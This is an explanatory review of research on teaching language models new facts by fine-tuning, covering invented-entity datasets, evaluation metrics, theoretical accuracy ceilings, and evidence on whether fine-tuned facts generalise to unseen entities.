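# Teaching language models new facts by fine-tuning, and whether the learning carries over to unseen entities

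## What it means to teach a model a fact, and what could carry over

Knowledge injection means further training a language model on facts it did not know, so that it can later state them without finding them in the prompt. Companies want it for internal documents, and developers want it for events after a model's original training ended. The usual alternative is retrieval, in which a search system finds the relevant passage and adds it to the prompt each time, leaving the model unchanged.

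Training a model on a new fact usually gets it to repeat that fact. Researchers disagree about whether the model can also use the fact to answer a different question, and whether training on statements about some people or places makes it more likely to answer correctly about others that the training text left out.

### From a sentence to a change in the weights

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, sets the weights using a vast body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of text. In both stages, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable.

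Researchers often write a fact as a triple of entity, relation and value, such as (John Doe, lives in, Tokyo). For training, the entity and relation become a prompt and the value becomes its continuation. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, used exactly this format, and computed the loss on the value alone. That loss is the cross-entropy:

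L = −ln p(Tokyo | John Doe lives in)

If the model initially gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, and it falls to about 0.1 when the probability reaches 0.9. Each training step moves every trainable weight a small distance in the direction that lowers L. At the output, the gradient pushes the score of "Tokyo" up in proportion to 1 − p and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability.

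This formula doesn't include Japan, the Japanese language or anyone else who lives in Tokyo. Many different weight changes would bring the loss close to zero, and some would tie "John Doe" to "Tokyo" only after the words "lives in". Feng and Steinhardt's group treats this as a communication problem. Training encodes the fact as a change in the weights, and the model has to decode it to answer a later question, using mechanisms it mostly learned in pretraining.

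### Which weights, and which text

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + (a/r)BA, where a is a fixed scale and B and A are two thin matrices that share a small inner dimension r, the rank (notation from Tan, Du and Feng, 2026, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*). A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

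An adapter's size limits how much it can store. Tan and colleagues trained adapters to memorise random token sequences on a very small model, and measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits stored per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Below that limit, the choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning may matter little. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning until the data exceed the adapter's capacity.

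Experiments on facts give a less clear comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) taught a small open model, Qwen3-4B, geographic facts about anonymised places, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA on a numerically compressed base. For each method, they compared the checkpoint that came closest to 95% accuracy on reworded questions. LoRA at rank 8 reached 79% and kept 97.5% of the model's score on unrelated benchmarks, while rank 32 reached 95% but kept only 73%. Full fine-tuning reached 76%. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, however, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning memorised facts substantially faster than LoRA. Zheng and colleagues note that their two methods also differed in compression and optimisation, so neither result shows which method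 is better in general.

The text matters as well. Continued pretraining feeds the model whole documents, and every token counts towards the loss. Training on question-answer pairs, the common form of supervised fine-tuning, counts only the tokens of the answer. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, set the two losses side by side:

- Continued pretraining averages −log p(token | all earlier tokens) over the whole document.
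- Question-answer training averages −log p(answer token | question, earlier answer tokens) over the answer.

Question-answer pairs cover only the facts that somebody wrote a question about, while documents cover every fact they contain but give no practice in answering questions. Even a large amount of text can cover facts unevenly. In *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues taught GPT-4 about recent sports events. They found that adding more training tokens could raise accuracy but still leave some facts thinly covered, so they generated examples for each fact separately.

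In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, after which the model answered 11% of exam-style questions correctly. In their larger set of experiments, question-answer pairs were generally the best format, except for questions that required using the fact partway through a chain of reasoning. Some of that advantage may come from learning the format of the answers rather than the facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that supervised fine-tuning can mix up the two.

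### Three senses of "unseen"

Suppose an experimenter writes a few sentences about residents of Tokyo and Paris, most of them invented so that the model cannot have learned the answers in pretraining. In this setup, every Tokyo resident holds a green card and every Paris resident a red one, but no training sentence states the rule.

| Person | In pretraining text | In fine-tuning text | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
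| John Doe | nothing | lives in Tokyo; holds a green card; runs the Heron Bookshop | green |
| Nell Brandt | nothing | lives in Tokyo; holds a green card | green |
| Paul Straal | nothing | lives in Paris; holds a red card | red |
| Mara Venn | nothing | lives in Tokyo | green, withheld |
| Ines Korr | nothing | lives in Paris | red, withheld |
| Emperor Naruhito | lives in Tokyo, and much else | nothing | green, withheld |
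| Lena Ostrow | nothing | nothing | red, withheld |

One further training sentence concerns the shop: the Heron Bookshop sells only atlases.

Emperor Naruhito is a *held-out known entity*, one covered in pretraining but left out of fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026) test such entities in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, for example by training a model on an invented fact about Paris and asking about Munich. Mara Venn and Ines Korr are *partly described new entities*. They are absent from pretraining, and fine-tuning states some facts about them but not the one being tested. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study such entities with a training set that gives one fact about every invented name but the associated second fact for only 20% of them.

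Lena Ostrow is a *wholly unseen entity*. Nothing in the weights links her to a city, so a right answer about her can come only from luck, from how common each answer is overall, or from a clue in her name. Real names do contain such clues. Before any fine-tuning, the model that Zheng and colleagues used preferred the right answer to a distractor in 71% of comparisons when the places had their real names, and in 58% when codes replaced the names.

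### A ladder of tests

*Recall* means giving a trained fact in the trained wording or something close to it. For example, if the fine-tuning text contained "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model should complete "John Doe lives in" with "Tokyo". Success shows that training lowered the loss it was meant to lower. The reworded questions of Zheng and colleagues also test recall, since they cover the same facts about the same places.

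For *extraction*, the question takes a form that training never used for that person. Suppose the training set also includes the question "Which city is Paul Straal's home?" with its answer, but no question about John Doe. Asking the same question about John Doe tests whether the model can extract his city from the plain statement. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran this test with 100,000 invented biographies, training on questions about half the people and testing on questions about the rest. They point out that a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" perfectly and still fail on "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" Under some of their training conditions, the model memorised the biographies but answered almost none of the test questions correctly.

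*Reversal* starts from the value and asks for the entity, as in "Who runs the Heron Bookshop?" The training data stated this fact only with John Doe's name first, so a right answer would show that the stored link also works backwards. The value must belong to only one entity, so the test could not use his city, Tokyo. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on descriptions of invented celebrities. For facts with the description first, the model named the person 96.7% of the time when the question kept that order. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, accuracy was 0.1%. Models such as GPT-4 easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stored.

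An *implication* is a further fact that follows from a trained one. Some questions about implications, such as "What language do people in John Doe's city speak?", combine a new fact with one learned in pretraining, here that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. Others, such as "What does John Doe's shop sell?", combine two new facts. Answering either kind correctly is *out-of-context reasoning*, which means giving an implication of trained facts that are not in the prompt. Feng and colleagues tested questions of the first kind, and their model succeeded. Dai and colleagues tested chains of two injected facts, and their models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the chained questions. The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Implications also differ in strength. A Tokyo resident necessarily lives in Japan but only usually speaks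 Japanese, and Mehri and Schütze call the first case entailment and the second statistical generalisation.

The top rung of the ladder is *the attribute of another entity of the same kind*. The fine-tuning text gave Mara Venn's city and the card colours of three other people, but not the colour of her card. If the model said her card was green, that would show that training on John Doe and Nell Brandt had changed its answer about her, presumably because it now links card colour to city. The same answer for Emperor Naruhito would show more, since his city would have to come from pretraining. Nothing supports either colour for Lena Ostrow, so if the model states one as fact, it is hallucinating even if the answer happens to be right.

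This test requires a pattern that can carry over to unseen entities. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a case with almost no such pattern. Researchers fine-tuned a model on the identifiers of some terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for biology, then tested it on 379 terms left out of fine-tuning. It gave the right identifier for 5.8% of them, and these successes were concentrated in the roughly 40 terms whose identifiers it could sometimes produce before fine-tuning. A right answer about an omitted entity may therefore reflect what the model already knew, so experimenters have to test it before fine-tuning as well as after.

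### How to score an answer

*Exact match* counts an answer as right only if the generated text equals the expected text. Allen-Zhu and Li use it, and give no credit for synonyms or partial answers. *Accuracy among candidates* ignores everything outside a fixed list of options and asks whether the right option has the highest probability. *Mean rank* sorts the same options by probability and averages the position of the right one, counting from 0, so lower is better. Take three language questions with two candidates, Japanese and French, and these invented probabilities:

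| Person | Right answer | Most probable next word | p(Japanese) | p(French) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Doe | Japanese | "many" (0.40) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Nell Brandt | Japanese | "Japanese" (0.60) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Paul Straal | French | "Japanese" (0.35) | 0.35 | 0.20 |

If the model always outputs its most probable word, exact match is 1 in 3. Accuracy among candidates is 2 in 3, because "many" drops out of the first row. The ranks are 0, 0 and 1, for a mean of 0.33. But the model ranks Japanese above French for everyone, including the man in Paris. Mehri and Schütze guard against this by computing accuracy separately for each answer and averaging the results. Here that gives 100% for Japanese and 0% for French, or 50% overall, the same as guessing.

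Mean ranks from different experiments are not directly comparable. Feng and colleagues rank 20 options, so guessing gives a mean rank of 9.5. Their model scored 9.25 on the language implications before fine-tuning and 0.00 after it. Huang and colleagues rank ten options, five for the stated fact and five for the implied one, so guessing gives 4.5. A model that had learned only to answer a language question with some language would score about 2.

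### Three readings of the evidence

One view is that fine-tuned facts stay isolated, meaning the model can recite them but seldom uses them when reasoning. A second is that new facts connect to what the model learned in pretraining, because pretraining already taught it how to draw their implications. A third is that fine-tuning links whatever occurs together in the training text, and answers carry over along those links whether or not the answers are true.

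These are interpretations of the evidence. Many authors combine them, and none has an organised group of supporters. Dai and colleagues report some of the clearest signs of isolation, yet they also recover many failed answers by copying the model's internal representation of an entity from one layer to another, so in those cases the model had stored the fact in a usable form. Stuart Russell co-wrote both the paper by Feng and colleagues, which explains how new facts connect to old ones, and the paper by Huang and colleagues, which traces true and false carry-over to the same mechanism.

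## How invented knowledge bases are built, and what they can show

Much of the evidence for these three readings comes from entities that researchers made up. With a real person, it is hard to tell where a model's correct answer came from. A model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted it from a biography, or its pretraining data may have included the same question and answer. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that filtering such questions out of the training text would not rule out the second possibility, because the question could also appear in French, in broken grammar or in a slightly different form.

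Tests built on real facts also become less reliable over time. MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions released in 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying documents. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26% without them, measured by word overlap with the right answers.

Some researchers avoid this problem by altering a real fact, such as training a model to place the United Kingdom in Oceania. The model can't have learned that in pretraining, but it did learn a great deal that contradicts it. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, estimated how much by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the entity and its original value. In MQuAKE-CF, a popular set of altered facts, 38% of these pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles.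 In CounterFact, another popular set, 10% do. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on altered facts with high counts, it answered only 18% of questions about related facts correctly. Such a low score may reflect interference from the old facts rather than a general inability to use new ones.

A model has no earlier knowledge of invented entities that could leak into its answers or contradict the new facts. The experimenter also decides how the entities' attributes relate to one another, how often each fact appears and how it is worded. *MixSD* (2026) lists other problems with real-world data, including ambiguous names and construction errors. It follows the example of PhantomWiki, a program that generates fictional worlds on demand.

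### The bioS biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li tested extraction on bioS, a data set of 100,000 invented biographies that later researchers have adapted several times. A program gives each person a unique full name and draws five attributes at random. It then writes a six-sentence biography, with one sentence for each attribute and one for the city where the person works, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. One of the invented people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

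A 2024 follow-up by Allen-Zhu and Li gives the exact sizes of the pools. There are 400 × 400 × 1,000 possible names, or 160 million.

| Attribute | Possible values | Chance that a blind guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 0.0015% |
| Birth city | 200 | 0.5% |
| University | 300 | 0.33% |
| Major | 100 | 1% |
| Employer | 263 | 0.38% |
| Work city | follows from the employer | depends on the city guessed |

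The five draws are uniform, so no birth city is more likely than another. They are also independent, so knowing that Forger was born in Princeton does not help predict her university. The program sets work city to the location of the employer's headquarters instead of drawing it at random. Many of the employers have their headquarters in New York, so a model that answers "New York" for everyone does fairly well on work city, and scores on that attribute should be compared with a higher baseline than scores on the others.

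Later versions treat this exception in different ways. The SynBio data in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) use pools of the same size for names, cities, universities, majors and employers, but only five templates per attribute and no work city. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) keeps six attributes and describes all the facts as atomic, meaning that none follows from the others. In the original bioS, by contrast, anyone who knows a person's employer can work out the work city from colleagues' biographies.

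Because each attribute is drawn uniformly and independently, a researcher can calculate exactly how much there is to learn. Specifying one person's five random attributes takes log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263), or about 47 bits, which makes 4.7 million bits for all 100,000 people. The model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on bioS had 124 million parameters. In the follow-up, they measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when training repeats each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, the model could store roughly 250 million bits. The attributes would take up about 2% of that, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the model's failures to answer questions about these people.

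Templates let the experimenter change the wording of a biography without changing its facts. In the basic version, each person has one biography with the sentences in a fixed order. Other versions give each person several biographies, shuffle the sentences, or repeat the full name in place of "he" or "she". With 50 templates for each of six sentences and 720 possible orders, one person could have about 11 trillion different biographies. In a companion set, bioR, a Llama model writes the biographies in a more natural style. Another set, bioD, replaces universities and cities with numbered IDs whose values are random strings.

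Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch on this material, so the models had no earlier exposure to Anya Forger. But such a model also has no general knowledge to connect her to. For instance, its training data doesn't include the fact that Princeton is in New Jersey unless a biography mentions it. An experiment on whether new facts connect to old ones needs a model with ordinary pretraining, and the experimenter then has to find names that the pretraining text didn't contain.

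### Names, renamed worlds and invented futures

The simplest way to invent such names is to string syllables together. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) joined two to five random syllables to make words like "klarbu" and "pimjon", then trained Microsoft's Phi-3 on statements such as "a klarbu is a pimjon". They ignored how common word pieces are, since favouring common ones would make real words more likely. The results still varied a great deal with the words used, so they averaged over ten random sets. A researcher who used only one set of invented names could easily mistake a quirk of those names for a property of fine-tuning.

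Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wanted names that look real. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), they broke real names into overlapping groups of two or three letters and counted how often each group follows another. The probability of going from group i to group j is

T(j | i) = count(i → j) / (sum over all x of count(i → x))

Sampling from these probabilities one step at a time produces new names with familiar letter patterns, such as Staakess, a city in Soldovadago. The drawback is that a model could use these patterns to guess a city's other attributes. For example, Norminsk, another of the invented cities, sounds Russian.

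Neither method connects the invented names to many other facts. Gu and colleagues started instead from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Their program samples a connected set of real facts, renames every named entity, changes the dates, and has a language model write documents from the result. Each new name suits the type of entity, and names that contain other names change to match. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto therefore becomes the University of Metrovale. The program then puts the real names back into a second copy of the documents. The two copies have the same sentence structure and the same 161,000 facts, spread over more than 6,000 documents, and differ only in the names.

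With parallel worlds, the same question can go to the same model twice, once about Hinton and once about Ardent. Gu and colleagues call the difference in score the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P(real names) − P(invented names)

When the model has no documents to read, it should score near zero on the invented names, so the gap between its scores on real and invented names measures what it remembers from pretraining. The worlds were used to study reasoning over documents, and no models were fine-tuned on them, but the design also suits knowledge injection. Consistent renaming preserves the real-world relations between a person's university, field and employer, which bioS removes.

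ParallelEvents, a benchmark that Zheng, Shao and colleagues published in September 2026, consists of 41 invented knowledge graphs in the style of Wikidata, each built around an event between 2030 and 2035, such as an election, a typhoon or a football World Cup. A language model drafted the events from real examples of the same type, and people checked the 24,530 entities for consistency and edited about 35% of them. For example, a typhoon's severity has to match its wind speed, and two disasters can't strike the same place at the same time. The benchmark keeps facts already known about scheduled events, such as a venue. Only 0.39% of the entity–value pairs occur together in 1,000 or more Wikipedia articles, so the new facts seldom contradict established ones.

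The graphs in ParallelEvents mix invented entities with real ones. For example, the invented Typhoon Kael hits Japan. This makes ParallelEvents a good test of whether a model connects new facts to what it already knows. But questions about partly described new entities and questions about familiar countries need separate scores, because the model knows far more about Japan than about Kael.

Mehri and Schütze keep the entities real and invent only the relation. They take a relation that the model learned in pretraining, such as the continent of each place, and assign every continent an animal at random. The training sentences describe a fictional novel in which each place has an emblem showing its continent's animal, such as a crab for Italy. Because of the fictional frame, the model isn't learning anything false about Italy. The text never mentions continents or the rule that connects them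 to animals, and it leaves out some places altogether. They built 70 such relations, each with at least five possible answers and at least four training examples per answer. The model can still give the right emblem for an omitted place such as Munich if it learned Munich's continent in pretraining and fine-tuning tied the animals to continents.

### Checking that an entity is really new

When the pretraining text is public, researchers can search it. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that counts how often any string of words occurs in collections of up to 5 trillion tokens, and suggests using the count for an entity's name as a measure of how much text there is about it. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) used the index to test their invented names. They studied the Pythia models, which were trained only on a public collection called the Pile. For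 each of eight relations, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters, they looked up 1,000 names, half real and half made up by another language model.

| | Median count, training part of the Pile | Median count, validation part |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 112 to 1,989, depending on the relation | 0 to 2 |
| Invented names | 0 to 2, depending on the relation | 0 |

The difference is large, but these counts don't show that every invented name was absent. A median of 2 means that at least half the names for that relation occurred twice or more. Srinivas and colleagues checked only a sample, because they had generated several substitutes for each real entity and considered it impractical to look them all up. Name counts are also only a rough guide to entity counts, because an exact search misses variant spellings and can find a different person with the same name.

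The same researchers found some indirect support by training a linear classifier to tell real names from invented ones using the model's internal representation of the name. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the classifier scored a real name higher than an invented one in over 90% of comparisons. The models evidently represent the two groups differently, probably because the real names are familiar, but the classifier could also be detecting a style shared by names that a language model made up. Srinivas and colleagues tried to limit such differences by asking for substitutes with a similar background. An Australian cyclist, for example, received another Australian-sounding name. This makes the comparison fairer but also gives the model a clue to the substitute's birthplace.

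For most models, nobody outside the company can search the training text, so researchers can't be sure that an invented name is absent from it. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 12 models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba using the invented names of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. Those names were screened against the GeoNames database for cities and countries, medical databases for drugs and diseases, and English word lists for nouns, with additional web searches for the places, drugs and diseases. Dies and colleagues still say that they can't guarantee that every name is absent from pretraining. A name that no current database or search engine returns may have been on a page that has since disappeared, or in a book that a company scanned. A search for one type of entity can also miss another. Alumil,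 an invented drug in their data, is also the name of a Greek aluminium company.

The alternative is to question the model before fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues used real facts from biomedical and academic databases, and asked six models 1,000 sampled questions from each. The models answered 3.8% to 4.9% of the biomedical questions correctly and 5.0% to 6.0% of the academic ones. For their experiments on the models' internal representations, they also removed any question that the model could already answer. Questioning a model works even when its training data isn't public, but it only tests recall, and a model may have read a fact that it can't state. The injected facts were new in the sense that matters for measuring recall, but many of the entities may not have been, because the models may have already learned other things about the same drugs or proteins.

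A set of invented people can also stop being new to models, because once researchers publish it, their papers and data sets can end up in later models' pretraining data. Gu and colleagues made their pipeline fully automatic partly so that others can generate a new world with new names when the old one has leaked.

### The ceiling on transfer

Suppose that an entity really is wholly unseen. How well could a perfect learner do on questions about it? All it has is the prompt. Let x stand for everything the prompt reveals, which usually means the entity's name and the relation in question. Let P(v | x) be the probability that an entity with that prompt has the value v, under the procedure that the experimenter used to generate the data. A learner that answers f(x) is right with probability P(f(x) | x), and no choice of answer can beat the most probable value. Averaging over prompts gives the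 ceiling:

best possible accuracy = average over x of max_v P(v | x)

The probabilities describe the procedure that generated the table, not the finished table of answers. If every company in a table has a unique name, anyone with the table can look up the answer by name. But a learner who has never seen a company's row can use its name to predict the answer only to the extent that the procedure made values depend on names.

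One invented knowledge base contains 1,000 companies, half with "Orchard" in their names and half with "Capital". The experimenter made 90% of the Orchard companies small and 70% of the Capital companies large.

| Name contains | Small | Large | Best answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 450 | 50 | small | 450 of 500 |
| Capital | 150 | 350 | large | 350 of 500 |

A model that ignores the names does best by answering "small" every time, which is right for 600 companies, or 60%. A model that has learned what the names indicate can reach 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%. Training on other companies cannot raise this further, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the 50 large Orchard companies from the 450 small ones. If the experimenter replaced the names with random codes, the maximum accuracy would fall to 60%.

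An accuracy of 60% would therefore show no transfer beyond a learned preference for the more common answer, and 78% would be nearly perfect, though a reader who expected 100% might call both poor. If the experimenter instead calculates accuracy separately for small and large companies and averages the two, as Mehri and Schütze do with their answers, always answering "small" drops to 50%, while the rule based on names scores 81%.

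If the experimenter also assigns each company one of 100 cities, uniformly and independently of its name and size, every P(v | x) is 1 in 100 and the ceiling is 1%. On 1,000 test companies, chance alone would usually put the score between 0.4% and 1.6%. With ranks counted from 0 to 99, the best possible mean rank is 49.5. A model that scores 1% has done as well as possible, so its failure to name the right city is no evidence that fine-tuned facts stay isolated. A score of 10% would mean that the answers had leaked into the training text or the prompt.

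The formula extends to the other kinds of unseen entity if x also includes what the model learned about the entity in training. In the example of the coloured cards, the fine-tuning data includes the fact that Mara Venn lives in Tokyo, and everyone in Tokyo has a green card, so the ceiling for her card is 100%. Training provides no information about Lena Ostrow, so the ceiling for her card is the share of the more common colour. Extra information can raise the ceiling but never lower it, because a learner can ignore whatever doesn't help.

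The same calculation gives very different ceilings for questions that sound alike:

| Test bed and question | What the model could use | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| bioS: birth city of a person with no biography in training | nothing relevant | 0.5% |
| bioS: work city of a person whose employer appears in training | the employer, and where its other staff work | 100% |
| bioS: birth city of a person whose biography appears in training | the biography | 100% |
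| Mehri and Schütze: emblem of a real place left out of fine-tuning | the place's continent, from pretraining | 100% |

Allen-Zhu and Li asked the third kind of question, which tests extraction. Independent attributes suit this test because no other fact about a person reveals their birth city. A model that answers correctly must have learned the city from the biography, and one that answers incorrectly had the information it needed. The same independence makes birth cities unsuitable for testing whether learning carries over to other people, since even a perfect learner would show no transfer. Work location can test transfer because, with 100,000 people and 263 employers, each employer has about 380 staff in the data, ample evidence for inferring where a new employee works from their employer.

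Two laboratories could thus fine-tune the same model in the same way and report opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning transfers, if one used randomly assigned birth cities and the other used emblems that depend on continent. Real companies fall between these cases, since their size, industry and location are related but don't determine one another. The same is true of the renamed facts in SynthWorlds and the events in ParallelEvents, whose ceilings are harder to calculate because nobody chose the probabilities in advance. For these datasets, an experimenter has to estimate from the data how accurately an entity's name and known attributes predict the answer, and compare the model's accuracy with that estimate instead of with 100%.

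## The case that fine-tuned facts stay isolated

The view that fine-tuned facts stay isolated rests on tests that models failed despite having the information they needed. For a failure to count, the right answer must follow from the training text, alone or combined with what the model learned in pretraining, so that accuracy close to 100% is possible. The model must also have learned the fact itself. If it can't recall that John Doe lives in Tokyo, its failure to name his language isn't evidence that the fact is isolated. Some of the best-known experiments meet the first condition but not the second.

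### Early experiments, 2023 and 2024

*Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can make inferences about a new entity from a one-sentence definition. For example, a model that learns that *Dracula* is a television serial in the horror genre might infer that people watch it, or that it could scare them. The researchers used models of 0.8 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned each model on the definition of one new entity at a time, then asked it to fill a blank from a list of options. GPT-Neo's accuracy rose from 34% to 58%, almost matching the 60% it reached with the definition in the prompt.

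In 92 of the 170 questions, the right answer appeared in the definition, so this may not be successful inference. The same training cut GPT-Neo's accuracy on questions about similar entities from 34% to 18%. The model had probably learned, in part, to favour certain words whatever the question was about.

Onoe and colleagues then used 1,000 real sentences from Wikipedia about new entities, with a few words missing from each. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the missing words.

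| GPT-Neo's perplexity on the missing words | Before | After fine-tuning on the definition | With the definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 38.8 | 36.8 | 22.5 |
| Sentences whose missing words appear in the definition | 21.1 | 12.1 | 3.2 |

The definition helped a great deal when it was in the prompt, so it clearly contained useful information. Fine-tuning on it gave little of that benefit, except where the model could reuse the definition's own words.

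"The Reversal Curse", also from 2023, reports a starker failure. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and divided them into three groups of 30. Training sentences always put the name first for one group and the description first for another. For the third, the model saw both orders in separate documents, which gave it a chance to learn that such statements hold in both directions. Each order had 30 paraphrases per person, for a total of 3,600 training sentences. For people whose names always came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description in 50% of new prompts, but never gave the right name when prompted with the description.

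To check whether a model stores the reverse link too weakly for it to affect the answer, the researchers compared the probabilities of the right name and a random name from the training set. Across 12 training runs and four model sizes, they found no statistically significant difference. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one. Changing the learning rate, switching to Meta's Llama-1 and enlarging the data set to 40,000 examples didn't help either.

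The loss function suggests why. For a sentence with the name first, the loss (leaving out the connecting words) is

L = −ln p(name) − ln p(description | name)

Neither term is p(name | description), so training can lower the loss without making the name any more likely after the description. Berglund and colleagues call the gradient update myopic for this reason, though they offer this only as a sketch of an explanation. They also found a similar asymmetry in what GPT-4 knows about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they couldn't check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

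Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure that month in models trained from scratch on the bioS biographies. They then tested other ways of using a stored fact. In these experiments, the models learned the facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning taught them only the type of question, again on half the people.

- **Classification.** A model that could state everyone's birth month perfectly still couldn't say whether the month was an even one, after 25,000 practice questions. The task only requires sorting 12 months into two groups.
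- **Comparison.** Asked which of two people had the higher-ranked attribute, with 100 possible values, models did barely better than guessing after 2.5 million practice questions.
- **Inverse search.** Accuracy in finding a person from their attributes was close to zero, unless the biographies themselves put the attributes before the name.

Even part of a fact could be hard to retrieve. A model might give Anya Forger's full birth date correctly but struggle when asked only for the year.

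Classification and comparison worked when the model used *chain of thought*, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. If it first wrote "October", it could judge whether October was even. GPT-4 can also say whether the sum of two small numbers is even without writing down the sum, as long as the numbers are in the prompt. The difficulty is therefore in retrieving a fact from the weights and using it without first writing it down. But these facts came from pretraining, so the result suggests that facts stored in the weights are hard to use in general, not just those learned by fine-tuning.

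Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google were selling in November 2024. They invented 25 people with names like Falekefud Rabajevu, gave each one six facts, and trained the models on 150 question-answer pairs. They then asked the models reworded versions of the questions, yes/no questions about a single fact ("Is Falekefud Rabajevu over 150 pounds?"), and questions comparing two people.

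| Accuracy | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Reworded questions | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Yes/no questions, before → after | 38% → 45% | 63% → 54% | 57% → 61% |
| Comparisons, before → after | 37% → 30% | 35% → 29% | 34% → 39% |

Wu and colleagues write that no model improved on the comparisons, but their results show a gain of five points for GPT-4o. The largest gain was seven points, for GPT-4o mini on the yes/no questions. Neither gain means much, because seven points is about ten questions out of 150, which is within the range of chance, and the researchers reported each model's best score over several lengths of training.

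GPT-4o mini provides the best evidence of isolation here, because it answered 89% of reworded questions correctly but scored no better than chance on the yes/no questions. GPT-4o answered only 19% of reworded questions correctly, so it may have done poorly on derived questions only because it couldn't recall the facts. Google's two Gemini models never got above 5% on the trained questions, and mostly replied that no such person existed. They stored almost none of the facts, so their results can't show whether stored facts are usable.

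### If a klarbu is a pimjon

People often learn about a new thing by learning what kind of thing it is. Someone who hears that a klarbu is a pimjon, and that all pimjons have a greev, knows that a klarbu has a greev. A model that could do this after fine-tuning would need only one sentence about each new entity to apply everything it knew about that kind. In the terms used earlier, the klarbu is a partly described new entity, and the ceiling for the greev question is 100%.

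Matelsky and colleagues ran this test on Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on one example at a time and measured how the loss on other sentences changed:

influence = loss on the sentence after training − loss on the sentence before training

Training on the two statements about klarbus and pimjons did little to change the probability of "a klarbu has a greev", which should have risen, or of "a klarbu does not have a greev", which should have fallen. Similarly, a model trained on statements that A causes B, B causes C, and so on up to Z assigned "A causes Z" no higher probability than "Z causes A". When given the statements in the prompt instead, the model mostly favoured the right conclusions, though it remained too sensitive to word order on questions of set membership.

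This is weak evidence that fine-tuned facts stay isolated. Each model was trained for a single pass over about one example, with a learning rate of 0.000001. The researchers found that training on a sentence often didn't affect that sentence more than it affected others. A model that has hardly learned that a klarbu is a pimjon can't be expected to draw conclusions from that fact.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, trained a larger model for much longer and checked that it had learned the material. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on several sets of invented facts and compared it with the original model given the same facts in the prompt. Their tests of factual knowledge score a fixed set of possible answers by the probability the model assigns to each. Their success in training Gemini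 suggests that the Gemini failures in FineTuneBench came from the commercial service or its default settings.

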